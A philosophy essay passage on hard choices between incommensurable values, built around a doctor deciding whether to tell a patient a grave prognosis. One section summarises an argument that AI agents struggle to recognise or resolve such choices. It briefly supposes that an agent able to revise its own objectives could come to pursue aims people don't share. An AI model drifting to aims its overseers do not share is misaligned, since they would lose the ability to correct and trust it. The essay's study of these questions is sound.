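Herlitz also argues that the justification for such a choice is weak, and this is harder to answer. A doctor choosing between two equally good acts can fully defend either by saying that it was at least as good as anything else. If the acts are incommensurable, the doctor can say only that nothing else was better. That is enough justification for choosing a holiday, but a patient who learns that her doctor kept a grave prognosis from her might reasonably expect more.

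### Turning to a second-order value

On Levi's account, when several acts remain admissible, the agent compares them on a second-order value, and then on others if necessary. The doctor might ask which act is easier to reverse. This favours withholding the news, because the doctor can still give it tomorrow but can't take it back once the patient has heard it.

Chang discusses this kind of move in *Introduction*, from a 1997 collection on incommensurability. Someone who can't tell whether a Hitchcock thriller or a concert of Bach played on wine glasses would be more enjoyable might decide by novelty instead. That choice can be justified, but only with respect to novelty. Similarly, the doctor may have shown that withholding is easier to reverse, but not that it is better for the patient. And if the two acts are incomparable on the second value too, that value doesn't settle the choice either.

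Using a second value can also make a ranking circular when new options appear. Herlitz imagines a Chablis that is more enjoyable than a Pinot Grigio, and a Bordeaux that can't be ranked against either for enjoyment. The Pinot Grigio is the most environmentally friendly, then the Bordeaux, then the Chablis. Someone who compares the wines in pairs, and uses the environment whenever enjoyment gives no answer, will rank the Chablis above the Pinot Grigio, the Pinot Grigio above the Bordeaux, and the Bordeaux above the Chablis.

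Levi's procedure avoids the circle because it removes the inadmissible options before it brings in the second value. But it can still go wrong when someone refines the acts. Suppose the doctor's second value is to ask as little as possible of the family. Plain telling requires nothing of them, withholding requires them to keep up a pretence for a few days, and telling with the sister there requires her to take a week off work. If the only options are plain telling and withholding, the doctor tells the patient. Then the doctor thinks of inviting the sister. Plain telling is now inadmissible, because the new act is better on both honesty and compassion. Withholding requires less of the family than the new act, so the doctor now withholds, even though the only change was the addition of a better way to tell the patient.

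This happens because the act is dropped without regard to how it does on the second value. The doctor could avoid the problem by treating the burden on the family as a third value from the start. Plain telling would then stay on the list, but no act would be best on all three values.

### Making a commitment

Chang (2017) thinks that some hard choices let people create reasons. When two options are on a par, the reasons the world supplies favour neither, but a person can put their will behind some feature of one option and so gain a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between law and philosophy can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. They may then have most reason to become a philosopher, although another person in the same position could have committed to the security of law. A person can also *drift*, choosing an option without committing to it, perhaps to please their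 parents. Chang considers both responses rational, but thinks it would be irrational to choose between such careers by tossing a coin.

On this view, the doctor could commit to being candid with patients, which would give the doctor a new reason to tell this patient. The view also implies a different verdict on the doctor who withheld on Monday and told on Tuesday. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Chang argues that people may rationally change direction in life even when this leaves them with something worse than they could have had. For example, someone could turn down a job in banking to become an interior designer, and later leave design for the same banking job without its annual bonus. Chang sees no mistake in this as long as the options are on a par.

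Broome replies that commitments solve only part of the problem. A doctor who is committed to candour still has to weigh it against other things, and that choice may be just as hard as the original one. Chang also accepts that reasons don't guide people in deciding what to commit to. This freedom may be welcome when people choose a career, because they live with the result themselves. It is less welcome when a patient has to live with the doctor's commitment, which could equally well have gone the other way and so may look to the patient much like a coin toss.

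The patient, however, can also make commitments. If she commits to facing her illness with full knowledge, that gives the doctor a reason to tell her, and the reason doesn't come from the doctor's own will. So Chang's account arguably supports asking the patient how much she wants to know, where possible, more than it supports the doctor deciding alone.

### Treating the weights as vague

Broome treats "better" as vague. He gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose during the Second World War between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. If the choice is a borderline case, neither option is definitely permissible, but each can be more or less permissible. The safer the journey to Britain, the more permissible it is for the student to leave.

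Partial improvements therefore matter. If the acceptable ways of making "better overall" precise are the weights between 0 and 1, plain telling beats withholding at every weight below 5/7, and telling with the sister there beats it at every weight up to 6/7. Telling with the sister there is therefore more permissible than plain telling as an alternative to withholding, even though it doesn't dominate withholding.

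Vagueness also explains what was wrong with the choices on Monday and Tuesday. Withholding on Monday, instead of telling the patient with the sister there, was a mistake if w is below 6/7. Telling the patient plainly on Tuesday, instead of continuing to withhold, was a mistake if w is above 5/7. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so the doctor definitely made a mistake, although there may be no fact about which choice was the mistake. Broome doesn't conclude that the doctor must stick to Monday's decision. A doctor who regrets it may be right to tell the patient on Tuesday, late and without the sister.

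Chang's main objection is that people can settle vague cases by stipulation, but not hard choices. If a man is a borderline case of baldness, we can decide to call him bald, and no further question remains. But if the doctor stipulates that w is 0.7 and tells the patient, whether telling was better is as open as before. Chang calls this *resolutional remainder* and takes it as evidence that hard choices aren't cases of vagueness.

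The objection has some force, though it may show only that people care more about how to treat a patient than about how to use the word "bald". A more practical difficulty is that if telling and withholding are both borderline permissible, the doctor still has to pick one, and their degrees of permissibility don't determine which.

### Refusing to trade

A doctor who thinks that keeping a patient uninformed fails to respect her as a rational agent has a more definite answer. This doctor treats honesty as a limit on the available acts, which rules out withholding, and then chooses the most compassionate act that remains. If (6, 5) is a gentler conversation that still leaves the patient with a true understanding of her illness, the doctor should prefer it to (10, 3), because respecting her as a rational agent does not require the highest possible score for honesty. The doctor can choose this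 way without weighting the two values, but needs an account of what respect requires.

The drawback of this answer is that no amount of suffering can change it. Even if telling this patient scored 0 for compassion instead of 4, the doctor would still have to tell her. Many people who accept the limit in ordinary cases would want an exception for a patient who might harm herself on hearing the news, and it is hard to say where the exception begins without weighing one value against the other.

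Refusing to trade also gives no answer when every option sacrifices something that must not be traded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces Sophie to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, the guard will have both killed. Treat each child's survival as a separate value. Compared with refusing, saving either child is then better on one value and no worse on the other, so dominance rules out refusing. But dominance doesn't determine which child to save, and neither does the belief that a child's life must never be traded. A strict Kantian might answer that Sophie must take no part in the guard's scheme, but then both children would die.

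### Hard choices for AI agents

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that software faces two versions of this difficulty. One, the *Identification Problem*, is that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise a hard choice. Many of them combine their objectives into one weighted score, which always produces a winner or a tie. Others list every option that no other option dominates, but Wang notes that such a list could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, so it doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. Wang's tentative solution is an ensemble of reward models, each with slightly different weights. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it, and if they conflict, the agent classifies the choice as hard. For example, with weights on compassion of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the first two models would score plain telling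 above withholding and the third would not, while all three would score telling with the sister there above withholding. This amounts to checking a few admissible weights, so someone still has to decide which weights to include. Wang has not built or tested such a system.

The *Resolution Problem* would remain. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation that changes one's own objectives, and no known technology lets AI agents do this as people do. An agent that detects a hard choice could pass it to a person, which is often too slow for a self-driving car, or pick at random, which seems wrong when much is at stake. If the agent could revise its own objectives, it might resolve the choice, but it could also come to pursue aims that people don't share. The argument works best for systems with an explicit score, such as the planners in self-driving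 cars. Agents built on large language models can already describe a choice as hard and ask for instructions. Wang replies that they are predicting text and not weighing real options, but this claim is more contestable now that such systems act on their own.

### Whether anything is left over

In 1965, Bernard Williams argued that people can't solve every moral conflict "without remainder". Someone who has to break one obligation to meet a more important one may act for the best, but the first obligation still holds, so they may have reason to regret breaking it and perhaps to make amends.

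If a doctor weighs the values and tells the patient plainly, the lost compassion may call for something more, such as coming back in the evening to sit with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports James Griffin's point that even when someone clearly makes the better choice, what they gain may not replace what they gave up. For example, someone who prefers vanilla ice cream can take two scoops of it and still miss the chocolate. A remaining loss therefore doesn't show that the options were incommensurable.

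If the doctor instead finds a way to tell the patient and it scores (9, 7), the patient gets more honesty and more compassion than withholding would have given her. The doctor hasn't sacrificed either value for the other, so the usual source of remainder is missing, which is an advantage over weighing.

The advantage holds only for losses that appear in the scores. If the doctor promised the family to say nothing, telling the patient breaks that promise even if telling scores better, and the doctor may owe the family an explanation. Average scores can also hide a loss, such as when telling the patient in private leaves them overwhelmed. It also matters which alternative an act dominates. Saving one child dominates refusing to choose, but it doesn't dominate saving the other child, so Sophie still has something to regret.

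Searching for a better act can itself leave a moral remainder. A doctor who spends a day working out how best to break news to a patient has withheld it for that day, and may owe the patient an apology for the wait even if the conversation goes as well as it could.
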